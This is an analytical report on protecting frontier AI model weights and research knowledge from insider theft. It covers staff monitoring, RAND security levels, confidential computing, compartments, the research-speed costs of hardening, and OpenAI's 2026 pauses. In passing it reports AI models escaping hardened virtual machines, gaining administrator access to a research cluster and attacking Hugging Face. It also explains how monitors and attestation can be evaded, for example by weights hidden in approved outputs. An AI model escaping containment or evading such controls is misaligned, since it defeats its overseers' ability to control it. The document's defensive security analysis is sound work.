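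Both engineers copied files shortly before resigning, which suggests looking more closely at departing staff. If 200 of the 2,000 people in the example leave each year, and the lab reviews each one's last 30 working days, it covers 6,000 person-days. At the same error rates, the review would produce six false alerts, and if one leaver is a thief, an alert would have a 13% chance of being genuine. A review like this before 1 August might have caught Li's copying while he still worked at xAI, but it would have come far too late to catch Ding's first uploads.

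### Privacy, trust and wrongly suspected staff

Monitoring every employee casts suspicion on many innocent people. If false alarms occur at random at a rate of 0.1% per employee per day, each employee has about a 22% chance of triggering at least one in a year. In a lab of 2,000, that is roughly 440 people. Monitoring only the 60 who can reach the weights reduces the number to about 13, which is better for both privacy and accuracy.

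Employees may also object to a system that maps whom they meet and what they read. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, Google addresses this by excluding personal accounts, general browsing and private meetings from Facade's data, and by using records of access without reading the documents themselves. Google also explains the method to its staff and checks whether the results over-represent certain categories of employee. The limits are sensible, and Facade performed reasonably well within them. But Google is judging the fairness of its own system, which may not reassure an employee whom Facade has flagged.

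A lab that treats its researchers as suspects may lose some of them, and others may hesitate to raise safety concerns if they think the company reads everything they write. These are serious objections to broad surveillance of messages and conversations, which would still miss a lot. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that protecting ideas at the highest levels would require wider restrictions on daily work than protecting weights, including limits on researchers' travel and communication. Close monitoring of weight storage is easier to justify. It can also protect honest staff, because detailed logs may show that an intruder used an employee's stolen login to open a file.

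Wrong suspicion can do lasting harm, especially when it is based on nationality. LexisNexis' *Prof. Anming Hu Acquitted* (2021) reports that a judge acquitted Hu, a professor, on every charge in a case under the Justice Department's "China Initiative". Prosecutors made that mistake, but a false alert from a lab's monitoring software could start a similar investigation. In Ding's case, the suspicion was only partly supported. He did take Google's files, but the judge found that the evidence "merely suggested" that he later intended to make money from the Chinese government, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

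Ding and Li are both Chinese nationals, but nationality is a poor warning sign. If 300 of a lab's 2,000 staff were Chinese and one of them were a thief, treating nationality as a warning sign would put 299 innocent people under suspicion and miss any thief among the other 1,700. Rules about actions are fairer and more useful, though they can still affect some employees more than others. Google automatically limits network access for employees travelling in China, Iran and North Korea, which particularly affects people with family there.

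Monitoring will also turn up some misconduct that isn't a crime. Ding's lawyer told the jury that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employee rules into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury disagreed in his case, but an employee who emails a document home to finish it over the weekend has also broken a rule, and a lab shouldn't treat that as theft.

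The usual safeguard is to let a flagged employee explain before anyone draws conclusions. Ding had that chance and misled the investigator. A lab can do better by searching the person's past transfers before the interview and pausing only their access to weights and other highly sensitive files until a second analyst has reviewed the case. An innocent researcher might lose a day or two of work on one experiment. Delaney and colleagues want labs to give regulators confidential statistics on their insider-risk programmes. These could include how many of the people investigated turned out to have done nothing wrong.

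## What would it take to harden internal use?

Monitoring works best when few people can reach the weights and their work there is predictable. Research doesn't meet these conditions by default, so a lab has to create them. The main change is that researchers send experiments to the machines that have the weights and get back limited results, instead of holding the weights themselves.

### What each security level asks of research

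RAND's first recommendation is to keep every copy of the weights in a small number of monitored systems. It also recommends that labs cut the number of people with access, give the remaining users interfaces that make copying hard, run an insider-threat programme and pay skilled outsiders to attack the system.

Some labs may not have finished even the first step. SL2 already requires labs to keep weights only on servers, but Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that researchers' laptops sometimes still held weights.

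The table gives RAND's main demands on research use at the three higher levels. Each level also includes everything below it.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few central stores, on machines with no other use | Physically separate setups with a few defined connections | A completely isolated network, or tamper-proof hardware modules |
| How researchers use them | Through interfaces that resist copying, or in an isolated room | Through simple requests to special-purpose hardware that can't run arbitrary code | In person and never alone, or through the modules |
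| How much data may leave | For researchers running their own code, for example 1% of the weights' size a year | Over all connections, for example 5% of the weights' size a year, with the limit built into hardware | From the isolated network, at most 50 GB a month, after review by several people |
| Outside software near the weights | As little as possible | Only programs that pass a security review, which popular machine-learning platforms probably wouldn't | Only from extremely reliable sources |
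| Attack tests | An elite outside team with employee logins and the source code | Testers who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and regular attempts to get weights out | A dedicated team that looks for unknown flaws |
| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

A security layer is independent if it should hold even when all the others have failed, and RAND recommends that testers attack each layer separately. Labs may have fewer independent layers than they think. If the weight store, the approval system and the network controls all trust the same login service, an attacker who takes over that service gets past all three.

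The insider programme at SL3 includes background checks for all employees, new screening every six months for people with access to the weights, and an easy way to report suspicious behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. Reports from colleagues might therefore catch some thefts that software misses, such as engineers copying files from their own projects.

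RAND's experts had a heated debate about the limits on output. Some thought them extremely useful and easy to live with, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Both views are understandable because the effect depends on the work. SL4's example limit, 5% of the model's size a year, would let a one-terabyte model output 50 GB, an average of about 12,700 bits per second. At four bytes per token, this is roughly 400 tokens a second, enough for eight people to receive answers at 50 tokens a second each. Experiments that return small results could fit within the limit, but thousands of employees running coding agents could not. The lab would need many separate setups, and each one would give a thief another allowance. RAND says that the right figure needs more research.

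### Sending the experiment to the weights

RAND gives labs three ways to let researchers use weights at SL3 without handing them a copy.

The first is a set of functions that the security team has certified as hard to abuse. Such functions can support prompting and some fine-tuning. For fine-tuning, one function would run inputs forward through the model and another would pass corrections back.

The second lets researchers run their own code in a secure environment that holds the weights and limits how much data can leave. The third is an isolated room where engineers can do whatever they like with the weights on a computer with no outside connections. Nobody may carry storage devices in or out of the room.

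Researchers studying a model's activations (its internal activity as it runs) usually need the second option, because RAND's certified functions return only the model's final results. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a one-terabyte model internally represents that a claim is false. She has 10,000 passages of 200 tokens each, and half of them contain a false claim. The model has 100 layers, each of which produces 16,384 two-byte numbers per token.

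Recording everything would produce about 6.6 TB, more than the model itself. Keeping only the activations at the last token of each passage would still leave 33 GB, or 33 months of the 1 GB monthly quota that RAND suggests for each researcher. She can't take the recordings back to her desk, so she has to analyse them where they are. RAND leaves the procedure to each lab, but it might go like this:

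1. **Submission.** She writes the analysis and tries it on a small public model. She then submits the code, the passages and a list of the results she wants back.
2. **Review.** Software checks that the code uses only approved packages. A colleague and a security engineer read the parts that handle activations and results. They approve one exact version, identified by its checksum, for a limited time.
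3. **Isolated run.** The job starts on machines with no route to the internet or to other checkpoints. One program holds the weights and runs the model. The researcher's code runs separately, receives the activations and trains a probe, a simple classifier that tries to tell true passages from false ones.
4. **Output check.** Software compares the results with her list, subtracts their size from her quota and holds anything unexpected for a person to inspect. The system then deletes the recordings.

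She gets back one probe per layer (3.3 MB in total) and a score for every passage at every layer (about 4 MB). With a few charts, the result is under 10 MB, or 1% of her monthly quota.

The output check can't reliably distinguish a 3.3 MB probe from a piece of the weights, so most of the protection comes from the small size of the results. At 10 MB per experiment, someone would need 100,000 experiments to take out one terabyte, or 10,000 to take out a tenth of it. But 10 MB is plenty for passwords or training code, so the machine shouldn't hold those.

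This arrangement also helps against malicious packages. In the earlier example of an experiment with 294 packages, a single malicious one could read the checkpoint directly. Here it could read only activations and would have no network connection, so it would have to hide any stolen data in the approved results.

Labs that set personal quotas also need to limit the total. If 50 researchers can each take out 1 GB a month, an attacker who controlled all their accounts could extract a one-terabyte model in 20 months, or a tenth of it in two. RAND's examples conflict, since a yearly limit of 1% of a one-terabyte model is 10 GB, less than the 12 GB a single researcher's quota allows. A lab could resolve this by setting the total first and temporarily giving larger shares to people whose current experiments need them.

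### Research that fits badly

Low-level debugging is probably the worst fit. When a job crashes on a large cluster, an engineer may want to see exactly what was in a chip's memory, and that memory contains weights. Copying out one chip's 80 GB of memory would use almost seven years of a 1 GB monthly quota. The engineer also doesn't know beforehand what she will need to look at, so she can't list it in a submission.

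New training code is hard to secure because it has to change the weights, save checkpoints and move data between thousands of chips at high speed. A certified function for running a finished model won't help a team that is changing how the model works. Reviewers could approve a stable training program, but a team trying to make it faster may edit it many times a day.

Some interpretability researchers study the weights instead of the activations. Others train secondary models on the activations, and these models can be tens of gigabytes in size. Those researchers could leave the secondary model inside the environment and query it there if the lab supplies good tools for this.

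RAND's isolated room suits much of this work because it limits only what engineers can take out, not what they can see. It costs more and is hard to extend to many people. RAND also warns that guards may find it harder over time to make sure nobody is carrying a digital device.

An AI agent could take over some of the debugging inside an isolated environment and send out a short written diagnosis, so people wouldn't need access. But the agent would then have that access. OpenAI's models found ways out of hardened virtual machines in the company's own tests, so an agent that works directly with weights should run on physically separate machines.

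### How confidential computing protects weights in use

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and while they travel over a network. To run the model, though, a chip needs the actual numbers, and an administrator or intruder who controls the surrounding server may be able to read them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) describes the main ingredients for AI chips, which would work together roughly as follows:

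1. The lab stores the weights in encrypted form. The storage system never has the key.
2. A chip starts in a protected mode. It has its own secret identity, which the manufacturer can vouch for.
3. The hardware computes a checksum of the software it has loaded and signs a report that contains it. This step is called attestation.
4. A key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine, authorized chip and that the checksum is on a list of approved software.
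5. If both checks succeed, the service sends the key in a form that only that chip can read.
6. The chip decrypts the weights inside its protected area, runs the model and sends out the results.

A thief who copies the storage gets an encrypted file. A cloud provider's technician who controls the server sees encrypted data going in and answers coming out.

RAND's conditions are stricter. The protected area should generate the encryption key itself and never release it, so that there is no central key service from which an attacker could steal keys. The software should run the model and return its response, and be unable to output weights or keys. RAND also calls for protection against physical attacks on the hardware, which AI chips with confidential computing lacked when its report was published in 2024.

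Attestation doesn't establish that the approved software is free of malicious code. Suppose a dishonest engineer adds a few lines that hide pieces of the weights in the results, and two reviewers miss them. The chip will correctly report that it is running the approved program, and the key service will release the key. Someone who can add programs to the approved list doesn't need to fool the reviewers. SL4 helps a little with both problems by requiring at least 24 hours between proposing and approving a change to the code that handles weights, so more people have a chance to notice it.

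The hardware may also have flaws. OpenAI notes that researchers have found vulnerabilities in confidential computing on ordinary processors and that the versions for AI chips are unlikely to be perfect. Confidential computing also doesn't stop people from misusing answers they are allowed to get, for example by training an imitation of the model on them.

The approved list is hard to manage because research code changes often. If 50 researchers each change their code five times a day, the lab would have 250 new checksums to approve daily, and reviewers would soon stop reading the code. The lab would do better to approve only the small program that holds the weights and produces the activations, and to keep researchers' code outside the protected area. The small program might change once a month. But the activations leave the protected area in bulk, so the machines around it still need isolation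 and a limit on output.

For SL5, RAND goes further and proposes tamper-proof modules that hold the weights. These modules could answer prompts or do limited fine-tuning, but they would have no command for releasing the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024. It left open how such modules would share updates during training and how to stop weights from leaking through the results.

Experts still want both technologies. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts, who ranked confidential computing fourth and tamper-proof modules eighth among the most important areas for work on AI security. They ranked specifications for top-level attack tests second for cost-effectiveness. That ranking calls for some caution, because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such tests, and the company's researchers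 helped design the study. The paper discloses this, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The conflict of interest seems less relevant to the hardware rankings.

### Compartments for research knowledge

These controls do little to protect a training method that an engineer can explain in half an hour. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore define five separate levels for research knowledge, ISL1 to ISL5, meant to stop the same five categories of attacker as the levels for weights. A lab could aim for SL4 for its weights and only ISL2 for its methods if it thought thieves were more likely to want the weights.

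The levels rely mainly on compartments, groups of people who share one body of knowledge and keep it from everyone else.

| Level | How compartments work | Other measures |
|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | None | Private test versions of AI tools, monitoring of important devices |
| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive work only with people who need it | Encrypted devices, care over which research goes into training data |
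| ISL3 | The lab documents each compartment, lists its members and enforces the list in its login systems | No personal devices for research, limits on copying text and taking screenshots |
| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, with barriers in the operating system that bind even administrators | Exit screening, strict travel rules, planted false information to trace leaks |
| ISL5 | Nobody belongs to more than one top compartment | Work only at approved secure sites, possibly with living quarters |

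Suppose a training recipe depends on six secret methods and 300 researchers know all of them. If the lab puts 50 people in each of six compartments, a dishonest researcher can give away only one method, and a rival needs six recruits to get the whole recipe. But the team that combines the methods in a training run still knows all six, unless the lab can package each method so that the team can use it without seeing how it works. Without such packaging, that team would need the closest protection.

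Internal AI tools can undo the separation between compartments. A coding assistant that can read the whole codebase may accidentally reveal one team's secret method when answering another team's question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that security staff at frontier labs are increasingly worried about this. The remedy is to give the assistant only the permissions of the person asking, and to keep one compartment's documents out of the training data for models that other compartments use. At ISL4, the framework also rules out AI coding assistants that run elsewhere. A lab whose models write most of its code would presumably have to host a separate copy of the assistant inside each compartment, which would leave it with more copies of the weights to protect.

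The framework is a useful start, but it draws mostly on the views of security specialists. Of the 20 workshop participants, one was an expert in AI research and one in AI safety. The experts agreed that compartments were essential for protecting research knowledge, but a group with more researchers might have seen more problems with dividing that knowledge up.

### How close the labs are

In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, while a few advanced ones might have begun on SL4 and some were much further behind. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading labs at roughly SL3. It also credited Anthropic with one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with progress towards another, limiting outgoing data, though Anthropic's limits work through the network rather than hardware. There was less public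 detail about OpenAI.

SL3 looks generous as a description of research environments. Under RAND's benchmark, even authorized staff can't be allowed to read the weight files directly, but popular debugging and interpretability tools let them do so. A lab doesn't meet SL3 if its researchers use those tools on its main models outside an isolated room, however good its other defences are. The estimate also seems to predate OpenAI's July incident, in which models gained administrator access to a research cluster. Labs may well have many SL3 measures in place, but that doesn't mean they can stop most criminal groups and insiders, which is what the level is supposed to mean. Google claimed only SL2 for Gemini 2.5.

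Meanwhile, the models are becoming more dangerous to lose. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

OpenAI has since moved frontier training into an offline environment, a measure RAND expected only at SL5. It did this mainly to contain its models, but an environment without internet access is also harder to steal from. In its 2024 post, OpenAI called "airgap" an underspecified term and noted that people still have to manage offline computers, so the network they use to do it needs equally careful design. The environment still isn't SL5, which would also require in-person work, strict review of everything that leaves, and six more independent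 layers than SL3.

Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants US labs to have the option of SL5 within about three years of her 2025 talk. The Institute for Security and Technology's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists working groups on machines, networks, software, supply chains and personnel, as well as a planned draft standard and roadmap. Current work on SL5 concentrates on tasks that take years, such as building facilities and buying suitable hardware. A lab that wants the option by 2028 or 2029 would have to start on these now.

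Labs can't reach SL5 simply by copying the way governments protect secrets. Thiergart argues that US security clearances take too long for the AI industry, that many of the labs' technical staff aren't US citizens, and that few engineers would agree to live beside a data centre in the desert. She also considers it an open question whether a lab could serve a model at all at SL5. The task force therefore has to invent some of the measures itself.

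### Which measures to put in place first

The ranking below favours measures that block common routes to the weights and that a lab can introduce soon. The times are rough estimates for a large lab with a capable security team.

| Rank | Measure | What it mainly stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find stray copies, delete them and store the rest centrally | Theft of forgotten or poorly guarded checkpoints | Weeks to months |
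| 2 | Cut the access list and make permissions expire | Theft through stolen accounts | Weeks to months |
| 3 | Block outgoing traffic by default and cap the rest | Fast copying by anyone who gets in | Months |
| 4 | Have outsiders attack the system with an employee's login | Gaps in the first three measures | Months, then repeatedly |
| 5 | Move experiments to the controlled interface | Direct copying by insiders, malicious packages and agents | Six months to two years |
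| 6 | Use confidential computing | Theft by administrators, cloud staff and intruders who control a server | One to three years |
| 7 | Build isolated facilities and tamper-proof modules | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Several years |

The third estimate fits Anthropic's experience, since its clusters were blocking outgoing traffic by default within about five months of the start of its 2026 security effort.

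The controlled interface would rank first if the table were ordered only by what each measure stops. It comes fifth because it takes longer and depends on the earlier measures. If researchers can still find an old copy of the checkpoint on another server, they will use that copy whenever the interface annoys them. A lab could start with prompting, standard fine-tuning and activation studies, which fit the interface fairly well, and leave debugging and new training code for later.

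Attack tests are worth paying for before the interface exists, because they show whether the simpler measures work. A test that starts with an ordinary researcher's login would be particularly informative. If the testers reach the weights within a week, the lab learns that more people can get to them than it thought.

The last two measures shouldn't wait until the others are finished. RAND advises labs to begin the slow parts early if they need to climb several levels within a few years. A lab can specify confidential computing in its next order of chips with little extra effort, but it can't quickly add a shielded building to a data centre.

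*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with the riskiest internal models, which would also let a lab test stricter rules on a small group before extending them. But the lab should select whole model families rather than individual versions. If it secures a version without refusals but leaves the ordinary checkpoint in a research cluster, a thief can steal the ordinary one and train the refusals away.

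## How much research speed does hardening cost?

A lab probably loses a few percent of its research speed by adopting the quicker measures in that ranking, such as deleting stray copies and capping outgoing traffic. It could lose far more at the strictest levels, but no lab appears to have published a measurement of either loss. The best public evidence is OpenAI's experience in 2026, when the company twice stopped some of its most advanced training. Much of that delay came from containing OpenAI's own models, so it is an imperfect guide to how much keeping people away from weights would slow research.

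### Where the time goes

| Cost | When a lab pays it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding clusters and tools | Once, and again after major changes | Doing it while installing new hardware |
| Waiting for approvals | With every request | Permissions that cover several days of work |
| Computing overhead | Whenever the controls run | Cheap first checks that pass on only suspicious cases |
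| Lost collaboration | Continuously, and mostly unseen | Fewer, larger compartments |
| Harder hiring | With every new employee | Strict vetting only for people close to the weights |

Waiting is the easiest of these to calculate. Suppose one cycle of an experiment, from changing the code to seeing the result, takes four hours, and new controls add one. In 40 hours the researcher completes eight cycles instead of ten, or 20% fewer. If a cycle takes *c* hours and the controls add *d*, the share of cycles lost is

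*d* ÷ (*c* + *d*)

An hour's wait for approval slows a two-week training run by 0.3%, but it slows a 15-minute debugging cycle by 80%. A lab can therefore save a lot of time by approving a period of work instead of each run. If one approval covers four cycles of four hours each, the loss falls from 20% to about 6%.

The formula assumes that the researcher has nothing else to do while she waits. Someone with three experiments going at once would lose less. But AI agents increase the loss, because they shorten the rest of the cycle. If an agent cuts the four hours to one, waiting an extra hour for human approval halves the number of cycles.

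Lost collaboration is harder to measure. In the earlier example of 300 researchers split into six compartments, only 7,350 of the 44,850 possible pairs of colleagues, about 16%, share a compartment. Most of the other pairs would never have talked anyway, so the real loss is much smaller than 84%. But if two teams separately try the same idea and both find that it doesn't work, nobody will notice the duplicated work.

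Hardening also slows hiring. If vetting delays each of 200 new employees a year by six weeks, a lab of 2,000 loses about 1% of its yearly working time. Candidates who turn the job down because of the rules are probably a bigger loss, since the best researchers have other offers. At the highest levels of protection for research knowledge, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

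Caution can also help a lab keep its staff. Several of OpenAI's senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of its researchers would have followed if the company had not paused. This is one observer's judgment, and it concerns the risk of unsafe models more than model theft.

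### What OpenAI's pauses cost

OpenAI stopped different kinds of work at different times after its models attacked Hugging Face in July.

| When in 2026 | What stopped | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|
| After the July incident | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | A more limited way to execute code, fairly soon afterwards |
| Two weeks in July or August | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Other research and product work |
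| Still on hold on 18 August | The largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many workloads involving Astra | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Reinforcement learning and internal use, from 1 October |

OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The only public dollar figure is for the computing power used to investigate the incident, which outside experts estimated at $4 million to $15 million, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Even $15 million is only 1.5% of a billion-dollar training run, so the lost time probably cost more.

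The two pauses add up to about 25 days, or 7% of a year. OpenAI may have lost less than 7% of its research, because smaller runs continued and staff could prepare later experiments, but workloads that had to move to new environments were stopped for longer than the first pause.

The delay to products is hard to see so far. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development on 7 August and paused internal activities that fell short of its stricter security rules. A month later, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* (Deutscher, 2026) described GPT-6 Astra as the company's latest model. Astra's quick arrival doesn't show that the pause caused little delay overall, because chief executive Sam Altman had said that it would affect later releases.

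Monitoring has an ongoing compute overhead, which OpenAI estimated in August at roughly 20% of the inference compute (the computing power used to run a model) being monitored, with large differences between workloads. Forlini described this as an average 20% burden on "aspects of training", which readers could easily mistake for a 20% cut in research speed.

The effect on a lab depends on how much of its computing power goes to monitored inference. Suppose that share is *s* before monitoring starts, and the lab can't buy more chips. Its useful work then falls by

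0.2*s* ÷ (1 + 0.2*s*)

If monitored inference uses a quarter of the lab's compute, the loss is about 5%. The loss is 9% if it uses half and 17% if it uses all of it. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI had not disclosed the share.

The computing power used for monitoring has probably grown since August. By November, OpenAI was monitoring all inference by frontier models in research and internal deployment, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese summary of the company's safeguards. The article also mentions a team of 10,000 agents that OpenAI assembled to solve a famous mathematical problem about fluid flow. At the August rate, monitoring that team would take as much computing power as running another 2,000 agents, though OpenAI may have reduced the rate by then.

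### Containing models or guarding against people?

Some of OpenAI's 2026 costs would also fall on a lab whose only aim was to stop people from stealing weights. Others would not.

| Cost at OpenAI | Would guarding weights against people cost this too? |
|---|---|
| Pausing training | Rarely, because a lab can tighten staff access while a run continues |
| Moving workloads to isolated environments | Mostly, because the same barriers limit what an intruder can reach |
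| Training without live internet access | Only at the strictest levels |
| Monitoring models' reasoning and actions | Only slightly, because logs of who read the weights need far less computing power |
| Removing standing access and shared services | Yes |

The pauses and the monitoring bill are the least informative about weight security, although they attracted the most attention. OpenAI paused partly to collect evidence about how its models behave, and a lab doesn't need that evidence to require two people to approve access to a checkpoint.

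OpenAI's figures also leave out slowdowns that come mainly from guarding against people, such as approval queues, compartments and vetting. In September, the company proposed requiring safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, which would add a recurring review for containment. A lab could use the same review to guard against people by checking access to the weights.

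### Would strict security cost a lab its lead?

Jeffrey Ladish, who worked on security at Anthropic until 2022 and now directs the nonprofit Palisade Research, thinks the strictest security would put a lab at a competitive disadvantage, but he wants labs to pay for it anyway. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he guessed that defending against the most capable states would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. He admitted the estimate was not well calibrated, but nobody seems to have published a better one.

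How long a lab can keep its lead depends heavily on how much security slows it down. As a simple model, suppose a lab is three months ahead of a rival that works equally fast. If security cuts the lab's speed by 5%, it loses 0.6 months of progress a year, so the lead lasts five years. A 20% cut would use up the lead in 15 months, and a cut of one third in nine. Ladish's figure of one third is a share of the budget, and spending doesn't translate neatly into speed, but the worry about losing the lead is serious if the slowdown is that large and looks exaggerated if it is 5%.

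The usual reply to the worry that hardening slows research is that a lab loses its lead anyway if its model is stolen. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that leaked research methods could erode technological leads, and a rival who gets the weights can match the lab's best model immediately if it has the chips to run it. Ladish adds that a thief under competitive pressure may race ahead with the stolen model and skip the original lab's precautions.

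This reply makes a stronger case for security measures that slow research slightly than for those that slow it a lot. In the example, a theft by the rival wipes out a three-month lead. A 5% slowdown loses the lab 0.6 months a year, so it is worthwhile only if it lowers the yearly chance of such a theft by at least 20 percentage points. A 20% slowdown would need a reduction of 80 points, which is plausible only if theft was nearly certain without it. If the lab has a one-year lead, the 5% slowdown needs a reduction of only 5 points.

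These figures cover only the lab's own position. They leave out the harm a criminal or a hostile state might do with the model, most of which would fall on people outside the lab. Ladish similarly expects commercial interest to get companies to SL3, and perhaps some of them to SL4, but not to SL5. The calculation supports his view, since the strongest argument for SL5 is preventing harm to the public, and a company weighing only its lead would usually stop earlier.

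### How much friction can good tools remove?

RAND's experts disagreed about how much limits on output would hurt research, and the answer depends partly on the tools a lab builds.

OpenAI's Control Room, the system that can halt research jobs, requires little work from researchers. According to 日本時事新聞, it works in the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into every program they write. OpenAI also requires employees who use Codex to keep its automatic reviewer on by default. If an agent takes 360 actions an hour and the reviewer sends 1% of them back as risky, the engineer has about four to check each hour.

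In August, Anthropic argued that it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios. It has a tool that scans a model's actions, blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person (Fortune, 2026). Such a tool could well delay research less than a two-week pause. But Anthropic was judging its own safeguards, and after the open internet connection at its outside evaluator, it still had to check the environments where such a scanner runs.

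Tools help less as security gets stricter. Better software can shorten an approval from a day to ten minutes, but it can't replace a conversation that the rules forbid two researchers to have. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect that some measures at the top two of their five security levels could take years to prepare.

The optimists are probably right that a lab can avoid most of the friction from hardening up to roughly SL3, provided that it pays engineers to build the tools before it enforces the rules. If it enforces the rules first, researchers will spend the months before the tools are ready asking for exceptions.

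### Is slower work itself welcome?

Some prominent people would not consider all of the lost speed a drawback. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in a September essay that leading labs should voluntarily pace their development. Deutscher quotes him as wanting slowdowns to become "commonplace" until the industry has safety standards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the company's August pause and argued that pacing means giving labs as long as they need to meet a reasonable safety bar, rather than imposing a fixed delay.

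Toner's version is a good argument for a pause with a purpose, such as OpenAI's in August, but a weak one for security friction. An extra hour of approval adds a lot to the length of a short experiment and almost nothing to a two-week training run. A lab could therefore finish its next, more dangerous model nearly on schedule while the people studying the current one wait for permission, which is the opposite of what someone who wants AI development to slow down would choose.

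Safety work also needs to move quickly. Pachocki's plan relies on building an automated AI researcher to develop better safeguards, and Deutscher reports that Pachocki expects OpenAI's current way of monitoring models' reasoning to become less reliable. If he is right, delaying research on a replacement is itself dangerous.

One lab's slowdown may achieve little if other labs keep going. Pachocki seems to agree, since he told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries", which internal security rules don't do.

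### Safety researchers and outside evaluators

Restricting access to model weights most hinders people whose work depends on that access. Many of them study safety, including interpretability researchers and teams that fine-tune a model to see whether its good behaviour survives. Product engineers can usually work through an ordinary inference endpoint.

Small teams also find it harder to move to a new environment. Suppose the move takes three months of one engineer's time, whatever the size of the team. That is less than 1% of a year's work for a team of 30, but about 8% for a team of three. Specialised safety teams are often small.

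OpenAI dealt with this by moving safety and alignment workloads to the new environments first. That is the right order, because the lab needs the results of that work to decide whether other work can resume. Safety work was still interrupted, though, because the September pause stopped evaluations as well as training.

Outside evaluators lose a larger share of their time to the same delay because they have access for less time. If setting up secure access takes five working days, an employee with a year's access loses about 2% of it. Testers with a three-week window, the time one group had with GPT-5, would lose a third. Evaluators also benefit from seeing several versions of a model. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final candidates. If each version needed a new approval,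 the delays would add up.

A lab that shuts out external evaluators to protect its weights may become less secure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to use such evaluators. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research announced that they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. By then OpenAI had hardened its research environment twice.

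The remedy for these delays is mostly better planning. A lab can vet evaluators before a model is ready, keep an environment prepared for them, and start the evaluation period only when their access works. It can also account for their waiting time when it reports how long they had with the model. These steps take some staff time, but that is a much smaller burden than an evaluator losing one week out of three.

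Customers do not seem to have paid for the monitoring so far. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to them, The Next Web reported. The monitoring still uses computing power, and unless OpenAI buys more, its other research projects will have less.

### When one lab hardens and its rivals do not

A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown alone falls behind the other leading labs by 1.2 months a year, but if they all accepted it, none would gain on the others. Each lab might therefore agree to a shared rule that it would refuse to adopt alone.

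The events of August partly fit this pattern. OpenAI paused some of its training, Anthropic argued that it didn't need to pause, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's slowdown with Meta, whose chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that the real danger was the concentration of AI in a few companies. His concern is reasonable, and very expensive security could increase that concentration by shutting out smaller developers. But his argument doesn't address theft, since a stolen model gives power only to whoever stole it.

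The comparison between OpenAI and its rivals is not quite fair, though, because OpenAI had just had the worst known containment failure and had more to repair. Anthropic didn't pause, but it had still put resources into building its own monitoring.

*OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) describes a clause in OpenAI's safety policy that lets the company change its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to keep its own protection at "a level more protective". The clause covers released systems, not a rival's internal security, but the pressure is similar. Competition evidently doesn't always prevent a lab from slowing down, since in 2026, when OpenAI believed that Astra might be critically dangerous, it tightened its controls and accepted delays even though Anthropic wasn't pausing. Freedman expected the length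 and strength of such efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for labs to verify alignment internally.

A lab that hardens its security when others don't is more likely to keep its lead over a thief, because a thief who wants any frontier model will probably go after the least protected one. The public gains much less. If another lab has an equally dangerous model that is poorly protected, the thief can steal that one instead.

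## What must labs do and disclose about internal security?

If every lab had to protect its weights to the same level, none would fall behind its rivals by tightening security. No US law requires this yet. California and New York require the largest developers to publish and follow a security plan, but let them decide most of its contents. The European Union comes closer to a minimum standard by listing security measures, although a lab can use alternatives if it justifies them.

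### California and New York

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which have yearly revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires each of them to write, publish and comply with a framework covering ten topics. Three of these bear directly on internal use:

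- how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorized changes or transfer, by insiders or outsiders
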